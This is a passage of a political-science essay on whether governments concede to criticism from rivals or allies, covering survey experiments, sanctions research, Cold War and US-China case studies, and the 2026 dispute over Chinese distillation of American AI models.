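In a reply on the website War on the Rocks, a sceptic whose work Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo had criticized accepted that a country's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States has to intervene in one country in order to coerce another. The two sides partly agree, since Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found that a country that had yielded in some other kind of dispute was not clearly more likely to face a territorial challenge. In their own essay for War on the Rocks, they cite evidence from other fields, such as the finding that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm.

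Standing firm can also damage a reputation. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) describes work by the political scientist Joshua Schwartz, who used survey experiments, statistics and historical cases to study countries that fight to prove their resolve. If the war is expensive and has little to do with their security, the public may grow tired of fighting, and adversaries may notice. Something similar could happen to a government that does itself great harm by defying its critics and later has to give in.

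For the theory of shaming, leaders' beliefs about reputation may matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic, who found that among long-standing rivals, countries that had backed down in one crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. We would expect this from leaders who think they have looked weak and want to correct the impression. Such leaders may refuse a rival's request even if Mercer is right and the rival would have thought no less of them for complying.

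### What citizens think of a leader who backs down

The other possible penalty comes from a leader's own citizens. For *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) ran a survey experiment in 2015 on how the Chinese public would react if its leader made concessions in a hypothetical territorial crisis with Japan. They measured baseline approval for a leader who made concessions, then varied how the leader made them.

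Approval rose above the baseline when the leader promised to use economic sanctions instead of force, said that China was a peaceful nation, pointed to the damage a conflict would do to China's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. But approval fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in response to American military threats. The drop was especially large among nationalists and people with hawkish views.

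Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing *k*, the loss from yielding in the decision rule. The leader gives way in every version, but the public disapproves more when the United States has forced the retreat. The study also shows that *k* is not fixed, because a Chinese leader who wants to concede can make the concession more acceptable in several ways, including by making it to a neutral body.

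It is less clear that the public objected to the United States itself. In one version the UN offered to mediate, and in the other the United States threatened to use force, so both the outsider and its action changed. Respondents might have resented a military threat from a friendly country just as much. To separate dislike of the rival from dislike of coercion, the experiment would have needed a version with a polite American request or a threat from someone else.

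A later study by Quek found that a state can make it easier for its opponent to concede by reassuring it, appealing to norms, or making a counterthreat. The counterthreat reduced public disapproval of backing down, while the American threat in the 2015 experiment increased it. Perhaps people will forgive a leader for avoiding a fight with the opponent in the dispute, but resent a powerful outsider that joins in. That is speculation, and the difference may have more to do with the design of the two experiments.

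Leaders can also describe a retreat as a success. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarizes an experiment that Quek and John Koo conducted during the trade war between the United States and China. Some ways of presenting a retreat as a win reduced the damage to the Chinese government's public standing. But when the American government also used the same terms to claim victory, it could undermine those efforts, even if the Americans had backed down. A critic that wants a concession from a rival may therefore have to let the rival claim success.

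Opinion abroad seems harder to manage than opinion at home. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago 2024) reports experiments in Japan about the country's real dispute with China. Leaders who justified their retreat suffered less at home, and the domestic public also thought these leaders had done less damage to the country's reputation. Foreign observers generally did not share that view. A leader may therefore be able to persuade voters that a concession was wise while the rival still sees it as a sign of weakness.

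Governments often combine concessions with tough language. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) reviews three decades of crises in the South China Sea and elsewhere and argues that China tends to back down when it risks a major conflict, but keeps up its heavy rhetoric. Museveni may have done much the same over Uganda's anti-gay law.

Commentators sometimes assume that leaders defy a rival because yielding would hurt them, even when simpler explanations are available. After Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan that angered Beijing, China put economic pressure on Japan, but Japanese officials declined to retract the remarks. The Strategist's *Beijing pressured Japan over Taiwan. It only strengthened Tokyo’s resolve* explains the refusal partly by the damage a retreat would have done to Japan's alliances, its reputation and Takaichi's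 standing at home. That may well be right, but the article also says that the wider Japanese economy remained resilient, so Japan may have refused mainly because it could withstand the pressure.

### How foreign audiences judge defiance

A government that rejects criticism may hope to win sympathy abroad as well as at home. *Does defiance work?* (2026) used survey experiments to study how Americans react when Japan or China rejects foreign criticism of its human rights record. Defiance increased Americans' support for Japan, their ally, but not for China, their rival.

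The audience's relationship with the target matters, not only the critic's. People seem willing to consider objections from a friendly government but not from an unfriendly one. China gained no support from Americans by defying its critics, but its defiance did weaken Americans' support for the local people whose rights were in dispute. A government that cannot improve its own image may still find defiance worthwhile if it makes foreigners less inclined to help its opponents.

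The experiments vary which country is criticized but not which country criticizes it. They also measure American opinion, which is probably not the main concern of a Chinese official who defies Washington. Opinion in countries that are friendly to China or neutral would be more relevant. Nor do the experiments show whether Americans would have thought better of China if it had given way.

Breaking a promise may hurt a government more with a rival's public than with a friend's. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Americans read about hypothetical military buildups by China, a rival, and Japan, a friend. They were less likely to believe a country's next commitment if it had broken an earlier commitment to peace, and the damage was greater for China. If the same is true of promises made in response to criticism, a government that accepts a rival's demand and then does nothing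 may be worse off with the rival's public than one that refused at the start.

Hostile audiences may see a country as resolved rather than weak. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, asked people in the region around China how resolved they thought China would be in a crisis. Those who disliked China thought it more resolved, and dislike predicted their answers about as well as beliefs about China's military and economic strength did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a single concession would do little to make China's opponents abroad see it as weak. If anything, they may underestimate China's willingness to compromise.

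### What the critic gains at home

The rival government also has an audience at home. Bassan-Nygate (2025), in *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?*, tested whether Americans reward their government for criticizing others. In March 2022, 1,200 people read about an unnamed country that violated human rights. In one version the US government condemned the country at the UN, and in the other it did not. The violations continued in both versions, so respondents had no reason to think the criticism had worked.

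Even so, the criticism raised approval of the government's handling of the matter from 3 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Respondents also thought the government itself was more moral, more powerful and more respectful of human rights. But their average opposition to the use of torture in the United States fell very slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6. Bassan-Nygate attributes this to people being more relaxed about their country doing something bad when they feel it has done something good.

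A second experiment that June, with 3,000 people, varied whether the offending country had security and economic ties with the United States. Criticism raised approval by about 1.4 points overall, and by slightly more when the target was an ally, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Americans therefore seemed to approve of criticizing allies as well as unfriendly countries. However, the scenario described no damage to the alliance, and voters might be less enthusiastic if the ally responded by closing a military base.

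These effects are probably large partly because the alternative was silence. A government that hears about torture and says nothing looks bad, and respondents had nothing else to judge it by. The relationship is much weaker outside the experiments. In survey data from more than 70 countries between 2008 and 2020, people were slightly more likely to vote for the party in power if their government criticized more countries in the UPR. Few voters follow the UPR, so Bassan-Nygate treats it only as a rough measure of how much a government criticizes others in general.

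Critics can gain abroad as well. In *Champions and Pariahs*, Bassan-Nygate asked Americans about a case in which one foreign country criticized another. The criticism damaged the target's image and improved the critic's, and the size of both effects depended on US relations with each country. It also slightly strengthened support for the norm in question.

These rewards give targets a further reason to doubt a rival's sincerity. They also make it easy for two rivals to settle into a routine. An American president can please voters by condemning China, and the Chinese government can print the condemnation and benefit from the backlash. Neither has much incentive to stop, and the people whose rights are at issue may get nothing from either.

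Bassan-Nygate kept the outcome the same in every version of the experiments, so they don't show whether the critic gains still more when the target gives in. A target that worries about handing its rival a victory is worried about that extra gain. If voters reward the criticism itself and hardly notice the result, complying gives the rival very little, and the target has one less reason to refuse.

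### Military crises are not the same as criticism

The evidence that leaders can gain by defying a rival is fairly good, at least for China, but the evidence that they lose by yielding to its criticism is much weaker. That evidence comes mostly from military crises. The Brazilian experiment on climate criticism, which was closer to shaming than a military crisis is, found no sign of such a loss.

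Yielding to criticism should hurt a leader less than backing down in a crisis. A retreat in a crisis is usually easy to recognize, as when one side makes a threat and the other withdraws its ships. Compliance with criticism tends to be slower and more ambiguous, and the government can credit the change to somebody else.

The rival also gains less from a prisoner's release than from a surrender of territory. Territory makes the rival stronger, while a release gives it little more than a talking point. Other governments should therefore learn less from the release about what else they could extract. Lessons from one issue seem to apply poorly to others, so a government that gives way over one prisoner might reasonably expect more requests about prisoners, but would have little reason to expect a new claim to its territory.

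Yielding to a rival's criticism could in one respect hurt a leader more than yielding to a military threat. A leader who retreats before a stronger army can say it was necessary, and many citizens will accept that avoiding a war was sensible. Leaders who give in to criticism lack that excuse, but because nobody forced them, they can more plausibly claim to have decided freely. Which interpretation people accept probably depends on how loudly the rival made its demand and whether it boasts about the result.

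Researchers could use UPR records to test more directly whether yielding invites further demands. Among targets that received similar recommendations from a rival, they could compare those that accepted with those that declined. If accepting makes a government look easy to push around, the rival and other unfriendly states should ask it for more, or for harder things, at the next review. Researchers would have to exclude requests that the target had already carried out, since no state needs to repeat those. If the targets that accepted faced no more demands than those that declined, governments would have less reason to fear that one concession to a rival leads to the next.

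## When governments have given in to allies and to rivals

Economic sanctions fall between criticism and military threats. They cost the target money, so they cannot show what criticism would achieve alone, but a government that gives in to them also risks looking weak to the country that imposed them. Scholars have recorded how hundreds of sanctions disputes ended, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner has used such records to argue that governments concede more to allies than to adversaries.

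### Why sanctions might work better on friends

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with two disputes that surprised people who judged sanctions by the damage they did. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet it refused to surrender any Kuwaiti territory. In 1991, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded that it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to a freeze in return for the guarantees. Israel had faced much lighter pressure than Iraq, from a single friendly country that never threatened force.

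Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each government expects with the sender, the country applying the sanctions. If a government that expects more disputes concedes, it gives up what the sender wants and also enters the next dispute in a worse position, because the sender has gained something useful or has learned that pressure works. A government that expects few disputes can concentrate on the harm the sanctions do now. In the decision rule discussed earlier, sanctions raise what the target expects to lose by refusing (*p* · *v*), and expected conflict raises what it loses by yielding (*k*).

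The two opening cases fit this explanation, but the demands also differed. Saddam Hussein had gone to war for Kuwait, and giving it up was a far bigger sacrifice than pausing housing construction, so Iraq might have refused even if a friendly state had made the demand.

Expected conflict also makes governments readier to impose sanctions. A sender may accept a costly deadlock with a rival because the rival suffers too. It will usually threaten an ally only if the ally would lose far more from the dispute than the sender would. Drezner's predictions combine these considerations:

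| | Little future conflict expected | Much future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than the sender | Large concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only a little more | Sender does not try sanctions | Minor concessions |

The paradox in the book's title is that governments are most eager to sanction the countries that will concede least. Shaming has the same problem, because critics criticize rivals more readily than friends.

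The table also shows why simply comparing success rates would mislead. Senders sanction rivals that would lose little from sanctions, but not allies in the same position. Those allies might well resist, but because they are never sanctioned, they are never recorded as failures. Sanctions on allies would therefore have a higher success rate even if targets did not care who was pressing them. A fair test has to compare allies and rivals that stood to lose about the same amount.

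When Drezner wrote, most scholars believed that sanctions rarely worked. He thought they had paid too much attention to famous confrontations between enemies and too little to quieter disputes between friends. He cited a database of 116 episodes, compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, in which more than 35% counted as successes by the strictest definition and fewer than 30% as complete failures. Drezner (1998) tested his theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and reported strong support for it. In *Serious about sanctions*, an essay for a wider audience, he described sanctions against allies and friends as rarer but "far more successful". His examples include American financial pressure on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956.

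Drezner could not observe how much conflict governments expected. In *A model of economic coercion* (1999), the chapter that sets out the theory, he uses political alignment as a substitute, reasoning that adversaries expect more clashes than allies do. But aligned governments may also trust each other's motives or want similar policies to begin with. As with the UPR, a finding that they concede more to each other does not show whether the reason is expectations, trust or shared preferences.

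### What later tests found

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, list studies that found sanctions more likely to succeed against allies, studies that found no difference, and two that found American sanctions less likely to succeed against allies. The findings on rivals are more consistent, since three of the four studies listed found that sanctions succeed less often between antagonists and the other found no effect.

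Results can differ this much because researchers choose different factors to control for. Bapat and colleagues therefore took 18 factors previously linked to success and ran a regression with every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. They used 842 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that the sender never had to carry out. Two factors made success more likely whatever else was in the model: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Neither a formal alliance nor a long-standing rivalry between the two countries had a systematic effect.

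This is a serious problem for Drezner's theory, and he could not easily blame it on the choice of cases. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he argued that most successful sanctions should end at the threat stage, because a target that is going to give in has little reason to endure the sanctions first. But Bapat and colleagues included threats, and found no systematic effect of alliance or rivalry when they analyzed threats separately.

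Their measures do not rule out Drezner's theory. They counted each case as a success or a failure, whereas his main prediction is about the size of the concession. A large concession by an ally and a small one by a rival could both count as successes. They also looked at formal alliances instead of general alignment. In the UPR, too, Terman and Voeten detected no separate effect of alliance after accounting for affinity.

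Being allied with the sender may even help a target hold out against sanctions, since the target may hope that the sender will give up. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) distinguished sanctions that ended because the target complied from those that ended because the sender gave up, and found that senders were more likely to give up when they were politically aligned with the target.

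Policy advice has remained more confident than these results justify. In *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), written for the think tank CNAS, Dursun Peksen tells policymakers to expect more defiance from rivals than from allies. He may be right, but Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues warn in *Economic Sanctions* (2024) that estimates of sanctions' effects are sensitive to the choice of model, and that much of the literature ignores that senders do not choose their targets at random.

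Even the record of successful sanctions is less reliable than it looks. Felbermayr and colleagues describe a newer database with 455 cases in which the sender wanted to defend human rights. About 40% ended in total or partial success and 15% in failure, while most of the rest are still in force. But the database relies on public documents and official announcements by the sending countries, and a government that wants to end its sanctions has a reason to announce that they worked. Studying individual disputes, especially those with open archives, makes it possible to check what the target did.

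### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In the early 1970s, South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States had a defence pact with South Korea, but in 1970 it decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified records, cites research that identifies this decision as a major reason for the programme. Park feared that the Americans might abandon him.

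By late 1974, American officials knew that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in a bomb. They consulted France and Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, and then approached the South Korean government privately, without accusing Park in public. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had advised against "pussy-footing".

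On 8 September 1975, acting foreign minister Lho Shing-yong rejected the American demand to cancel the purchase. He said the plant was only for study and research, and that Japan was doing the same thing. According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023), Sneider replied that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea. The complaint about unequal treatment was reasonable, but it did not change the American position.

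The following month, the South Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll answered that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and said that South Korea might have to cancel if the United States insisted.

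Washington had considerable leverage over Seoul. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott* told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that officials wanted to warn Seoul that its plans could jeopardize American nuclear assistance, especially a pending loan for its second American-built power reactor. Canada made its own reactor sale conditional on an assurance that South Korea would not build the plant. France also had little reason to resist. One of its officials told the Americans that his government would not object to a cancellation if the manufacturer recovered its costs.

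By December, South Korea was asking what nuclear aid it would get in return for cancelling. The Americans answered that they would send people to discuss peaceful cooperation once South Korea had decided. In January 1976, South Korea reached an agreement with Canada and ended its talks with France. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

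This stopped the purchase, but Park still wanted a bomb. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* reports that he suspended the whole weapons programme only in December 1976, under immense American pressure, and that some work continued afterward. One reason was that the United States was planning to withdraw more forces. America's protection gave it leverage over Park, but he wanted the weapons because he feared losing that protection. Threatening to abandon an ally may therefore give it more reason to do what the threat is meant to prevent.

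The case fits Drezner's theory, and he counts the United States' campaign against its allies' nuclear plans in the 1970s as a success. But it is not a case of shaming, because the accusation had no public audience. It is also weak evidence of how South Korea would have treated the same demand from a rival. Few governments could have ignored a protector on which their survival depended, and the plant's seller was willing to give up the deal.

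Not every US partner gave in to American pressure. Pakistan was also negotiating for a French reprocessing plant but refused to give up the purchase when Washington pressed it to. The deal collapsed when France backed out, and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons using enriched uranium.

### The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It required each side to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help guide defensive missiles. The Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and in 1983 the United States accused the Soviets of a gross violation.

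According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most earlier American complaints about compliance concerned ambiguous parts of the treaty, which the two governments had clarified by negotiating agreed statements. The location of the new radar was harder to defend. But in 1983 President Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences that the treaty obstructed, so Soviet leaders had grounds to suspect that the Americans wanted an excuse to escape the treaty.

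The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and made accusations of its own. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet document published by the National Security Archive, objects to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Soviet officials also complained about another planned for Fylingdales in England.

Some Soviet officials knew that the American charge was true. On 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, wrote in an internal note that the Krasnoyarsk radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced the interior of the country. He added that the Americans disputed his government's numerous explanations about space tracking. The National Security Archive has a translation of the note.

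Katayev's note shows that he already knew anything a more trusted accuser could have told him about the radar, so the Soviet government was not refusing simply because it disbelieved a hostile critic. Distrust may still have influenced the decision, since an admission would have given the Americans an argument for abandoning the treaty, which was a fairly concrete reason not to yield.

The Soviet government moved in small steps. In 1987, it let American visitors tour the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested this might be "a way to acknowledge a mistake without actually saying anything". But at a meeting in Geneva in August 1988, Soviet negotiators still refused to dismantle the radar. The Americans responded that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*,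 the Americans also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given them legal grounds for leaving the treaty.

Both governments looked for a way to make the concession easier. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, offered to turn the radar into an international space research centre. According to the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, American officials considered letting the Soviet Union reuse part of its investment and issuing a joint statement about the treaty. Washington still insisted that the radar itself be dismantled.

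In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze privately told Secretary of State James Baker that the installation was an early-warning radar, built where it was for convenience and to save money. The next month, he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, a structure "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids," openly violated the treaty. *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him presenting the admission as proof of a policy of acknowledging and correcting mistakes.

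After its rival, the United States, had publicly made a specific accusation for six years, the target government admitted it was true and agreed to demolish the building. The United States did not dismantle its radar at Thule in return. Rivalry therefore does not always make yielding unacceptable.

But Gorbachev had much to gain by then. Arms Control Wonk (2019) argues that he wanted and needed a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and that the radar was an important obstacle. The Soviet government also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out that admitting the violation removed an American argument for building missile defences. And Gorbachev's government had not started the project. In the same speech, Shevardnadze criticized the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, another decision by earlier leaders, so he could present both admissions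 as a break with the past.

The accusation had also gained more credible supporters. Paul Warnke, a former American arms control negotiator, testified to Congress that the radar broke the treaty. George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith also criticized the radar. Smith had led the negotiations for the ABM Treaty, so nobody could easily accuse him of looking for an excuse to destroy it. The available records do not show how much these critics influenced Moscow.

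Drezner's theory can accommodate the case, because by October 1989 the Cold War was ending and Soviet leaders probably expected much less conflict with the United States than they had in 1983. But scholars could offer the same explanation whenever a rival conceded, so they would need evidence of what Soviet leaders expected other than the concession itself.

### The hacking charges and the Obama-Xi commitment

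The United States itself spied on China, but it objected to Chinese hacking on the grounds that governments should not steal companies' secrets to help their own firms compete. China did not accept the distinction between this and other spying. *Suspect and Victim* (2015), by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains that Beijing maintained that all cyber espionage was unacceptable. The two governments therefore had no agreed norm, whereas both sides in the Krasnoyarsk dispute had signed the treaty at issue.

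In March 2013, the US national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, publicly demanded that China investigate and stop the theft of business secrets. The Diplomat (2015) called the demands unprecedented and gave them part of the credit for an agreement that June to open a joint working group on cybersecurity. At about the same time, the former contractor Edward Snowden began leaking documents about American surveillance, which made it easier for China to accuse the United States of hypocrisy.

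On 19 May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, with breaking into six American organizations. It alleged they had stolen information useful to state-owned companies in industries such as nuclear power, metals and solar energy. The department had never charged hackers working for a foreign state, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* (2014). The officers were in China and unlikely to face trial. West Hawaii Today's *Chinese military unit charged with cyber-espionage against US firms* traces the decision to a White House plan to impose escalating penalties on China if it ignored requests to stop.

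China responded immediately. Its foreign ministry said the charges rested on "fabricated facts" and suspended the working group, according to Shine's *China rejects US cyber-espionage claims*. A Chinese government agency called the United States the biggest attacker of China's networks. China may not have given up much by suspending the group, since a Chinese observer quoted by the Press Herald said it had achieved little in its three meetings. But a senior American official told Reuters that cooperation against crimes such as money laundering and drug trafficking had also stopped, according to Silicon UK's *US China Cyber Initiative Withers After Hacking Charges*.

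Despite this defiance, the hacking may have declined. The Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry* summarizes interviews with current and former American officials, who said the Chinese military had reduced its theft of commercial secrets after the charges and had not substantially resumed it. If they were right, China rejected the accusation but partly complied. But the officials had an interest in showing that their policy worked, and they could count only the hacking they detected. President Xi Jinping was also tightening his control over the armed forces, which might have reduced theft by officers acting on their own, even without American pressure.

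In 2015, the US government threatened sanctions over commercial hacking shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. On 25 September, he and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, set up two high-level groups and open a hotline. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, the threat seemed to have worked, but it was an open question whether China had made a real change or only a tactical move to protect the summit.

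Because the wording applied equally to both countries, Xi could accept it without admitting that China had done anything wrong. The United States gave up almost nothing by making the promise, since it already claimed not to steal secrets for its companies. China, however, was accepting in practice the American distinction between commercial and other spying. Within two months, China had joined similar commitments with Britain and the G20 group of large economies, which made the rule look less like something Washington had imposed.

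The two governments later disagreed about whether China had kept its word. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal secrets from companies in many countries. American officials said this violated the 2015 commitment, and China's foreign ministry again accused them of fabricating facts. The earlier charges had concerned the army, but these concerned a civilian intelligence ministry, so hacking by the army could have fallen while other parts of the state continued. The public record indicates that China made a real promise and probably reduced one kind of hacking for a time, but it does not establish lasting compliance.

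### The stoning sentence in Iran

The order of events in Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani's case, discussed earlier, complicates Terman's view that Brazil had more influence than Western governments did. In early July 2010, Iran's embassy in London announced that Ashtiani would not be stoned. About three weeks later, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, offered her asylum. Iran declined the offer and kept her in prison until 2014.

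The embassy's statement did not cancel her death sentence, and Iranian officials kept giving conflicting accounts of her case. Brazil's intervention may have helped prevent the execution later. But Iran first retreated when the loudest pressure was coming from Western governments and activists. It could present the retreat as a decision by its own courts, much as Museveni could in Uganda.

Diplomats sometimes act on the belief that a friendly critic will be more effective. Conley Tyler mentions another of Terman's examples, in which South Africa agreed to sponsor a resolution about another African country because the people involved assumed it would be a more effective sponsor than a European country. The example shows only that diplomats hold this belief, which may or may not be correct.

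### How the four disputes compare

| Dispute | Pressure | Threat attached | Wider relationship | How the target could present its concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's plant | Private | Loss of nuclear aid and reactors | Close alliance, with doubts about American protection | As a move to nuclear cooperation with Washington |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Public, with private talks | No new arms treaties | Improving quickly by 1989 | As the correction of earlier leaders' mistakes |
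| Chinese hacking | Public, with talks before a summit | Economic sanctions | Tense, but both sides wanted the summit | As an identical promise by both governments |
| Ashtiani's sentence | Public | None clearly tied to her case | Hostile to the West, friendly to Brazil | As a decision by Iran's courts |

South Korea gave way about four months after it had refused the American demand. China made its commitment 16 months after the indictment, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit its violation. South Korea may have yielded faster because it was an ally, but it was also the only target that the critic approached entirely in private, and it depended on the United States far more than the others did. Any of these differences could explain the speed.

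The threats also make it hard to isolate the effect of criticism. In the three disputes where the target clearly gave something up, the critic could withhold something the target wanted: reactors, an arms treaty or a summit without new sanctions. These cases therefore do not show that criticism alone can make a rival give in. The accusation may still have contributed by making clear what the target had to change and by making it harder for the critic to drop the matter.

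A change in the relationship seems to have mattered a great deal in the Soviet case and much less in the Chinese one. China made its promise in 2015, when its relations with the United States were not improving, so a rival can make a promise even without a better relationship. It is less clear whether a rival will keep its promise without one, since relations had deteriorated badly by the time the United States accused China of breaking its commitment.

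Not every target needed a mutual agreement to save face. The Chinese pledge was fully mutual on paper. The Soviet admission was not, but Shevardnadze could present it at home as a new government being honest about an old government's mistake.

To isolate the effect of the critic's identity, we would need two disputes that matched on all these points and differed only in who made the demand. No two of the four come close, and the four are not a random sample. Scholars and journalists remember disputes that ended in a striking concession but have forgotten many in which the target ignored its critics. Records of private refusals between allies may still be in closed archives, which would make allies look more accommodating than they are.

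Even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The Soviet Union admitted its violation to its main rival and agreed to tear down the radar, so governments do sometimes comply with a rival's demands. China denied everything in 2014 but negotiated a commitment the next year, so a furious first reply does not rule out a later agreement. Katayev's note shows that a government may reject a rival's accusation in public while its officials accept it in private.

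## What happened when Washington and Beijing criticized each other's AI practices

In 2026, the US government repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies of copying American models, and the Chinese government rejected each accusation. Over the same months, the two governments began formal talks on the risks of AI. The dispute is a real case of rivals shaming each other over frontier AI, although the accusations were more often about theft than safety.

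### What distillation is

To distil a strong AI model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, at a much lower cost than developing them from scratch.

Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced distillation in 2015, according to *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Fudan University essay critical of the American position. Western researchers have used it too. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, for example, were trained on outputs of OpenAI's GPT models.

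Companies often use distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the method itself. The American complaint is about developers who evade another company's controls to get its models' answers. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic, an American company, accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In the same announcement, Anthropic called distillation in general a legitimate and widely used training method.

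### The White House memorandum and the State Department cable

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memorandum alleging that foreign entities, primarily in China, were using proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models on a "deliberate, industrial-scale" basis. He called for the government and companies to share information about the extraction, and proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Like Anthropic, he accepted that legitimate distillation was an essential part of the industry.

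The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the claims "entirely baseless" and a "slanderous smear" against the achievements of China's AI industry, according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). Hours earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a long-awaited new model, so people in China could easily suspect that Washington wanted to belittle a competitor.

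The State Department also sent a cable telling American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its stated purpose, quoted in Collins's *'Extraction and distillation'*, was to "warn of the risks of utilizing AI models" distilled from American ones and to prepare for further action.

The cable was therefore aimed at China's potential customers at least as much as at China. American officials might consider the campaign a success if foreign governments became wary of Chinese models, even if no Chinese laboratory changed its methods. But those governments had reason to be sceptical of the accusation, because American companies sell competing models, usually at higher prices. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, the United States had a motive to make the accusation whether or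 not the violation was serious.

### The charge against Kimi K3

Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and said it performed at a world-class level on several benchmarks. Senior American officials then said they would investigate Chinese companies' distillation of American models and might impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, and describes the statement as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3.

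The ministry said the Americans had no evidence and no legal basis for their threats. It argued that Chinese models had come out so soon after the leading American ones that copying could not explain them, and that some were already ahead of the rest of the world. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard and of "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere".

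The timing argument somewhat weakens the claim that a Chinese laboratory copied the latest American model, but it is less persuasive if the laboratory had been collecting answers from earlier American models for months.

The countercharge is hard to assess because the ministry did not name any American companies. Fudan University's essay gives one example. In March, the American coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without at first mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers found the Chinese model's name in the software's responses, and a Cursor co-founder then admitted it. This embarrassed Cursor, which had advertised its own training methods. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, and Cursor did not have to evade any controls to get it. Building on a published model is also different from training on another model's answers.

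The essay's case for hypocrisy is stronger on books. American developers trained their models on authors' work without asking permission, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. After Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories, Elon Musk mocked it for complaining about the theft of things it had itself stolen. This apparent hypocrisy may well have weakened the American case abroad, as Terman would expect, but the accusation could still be true.

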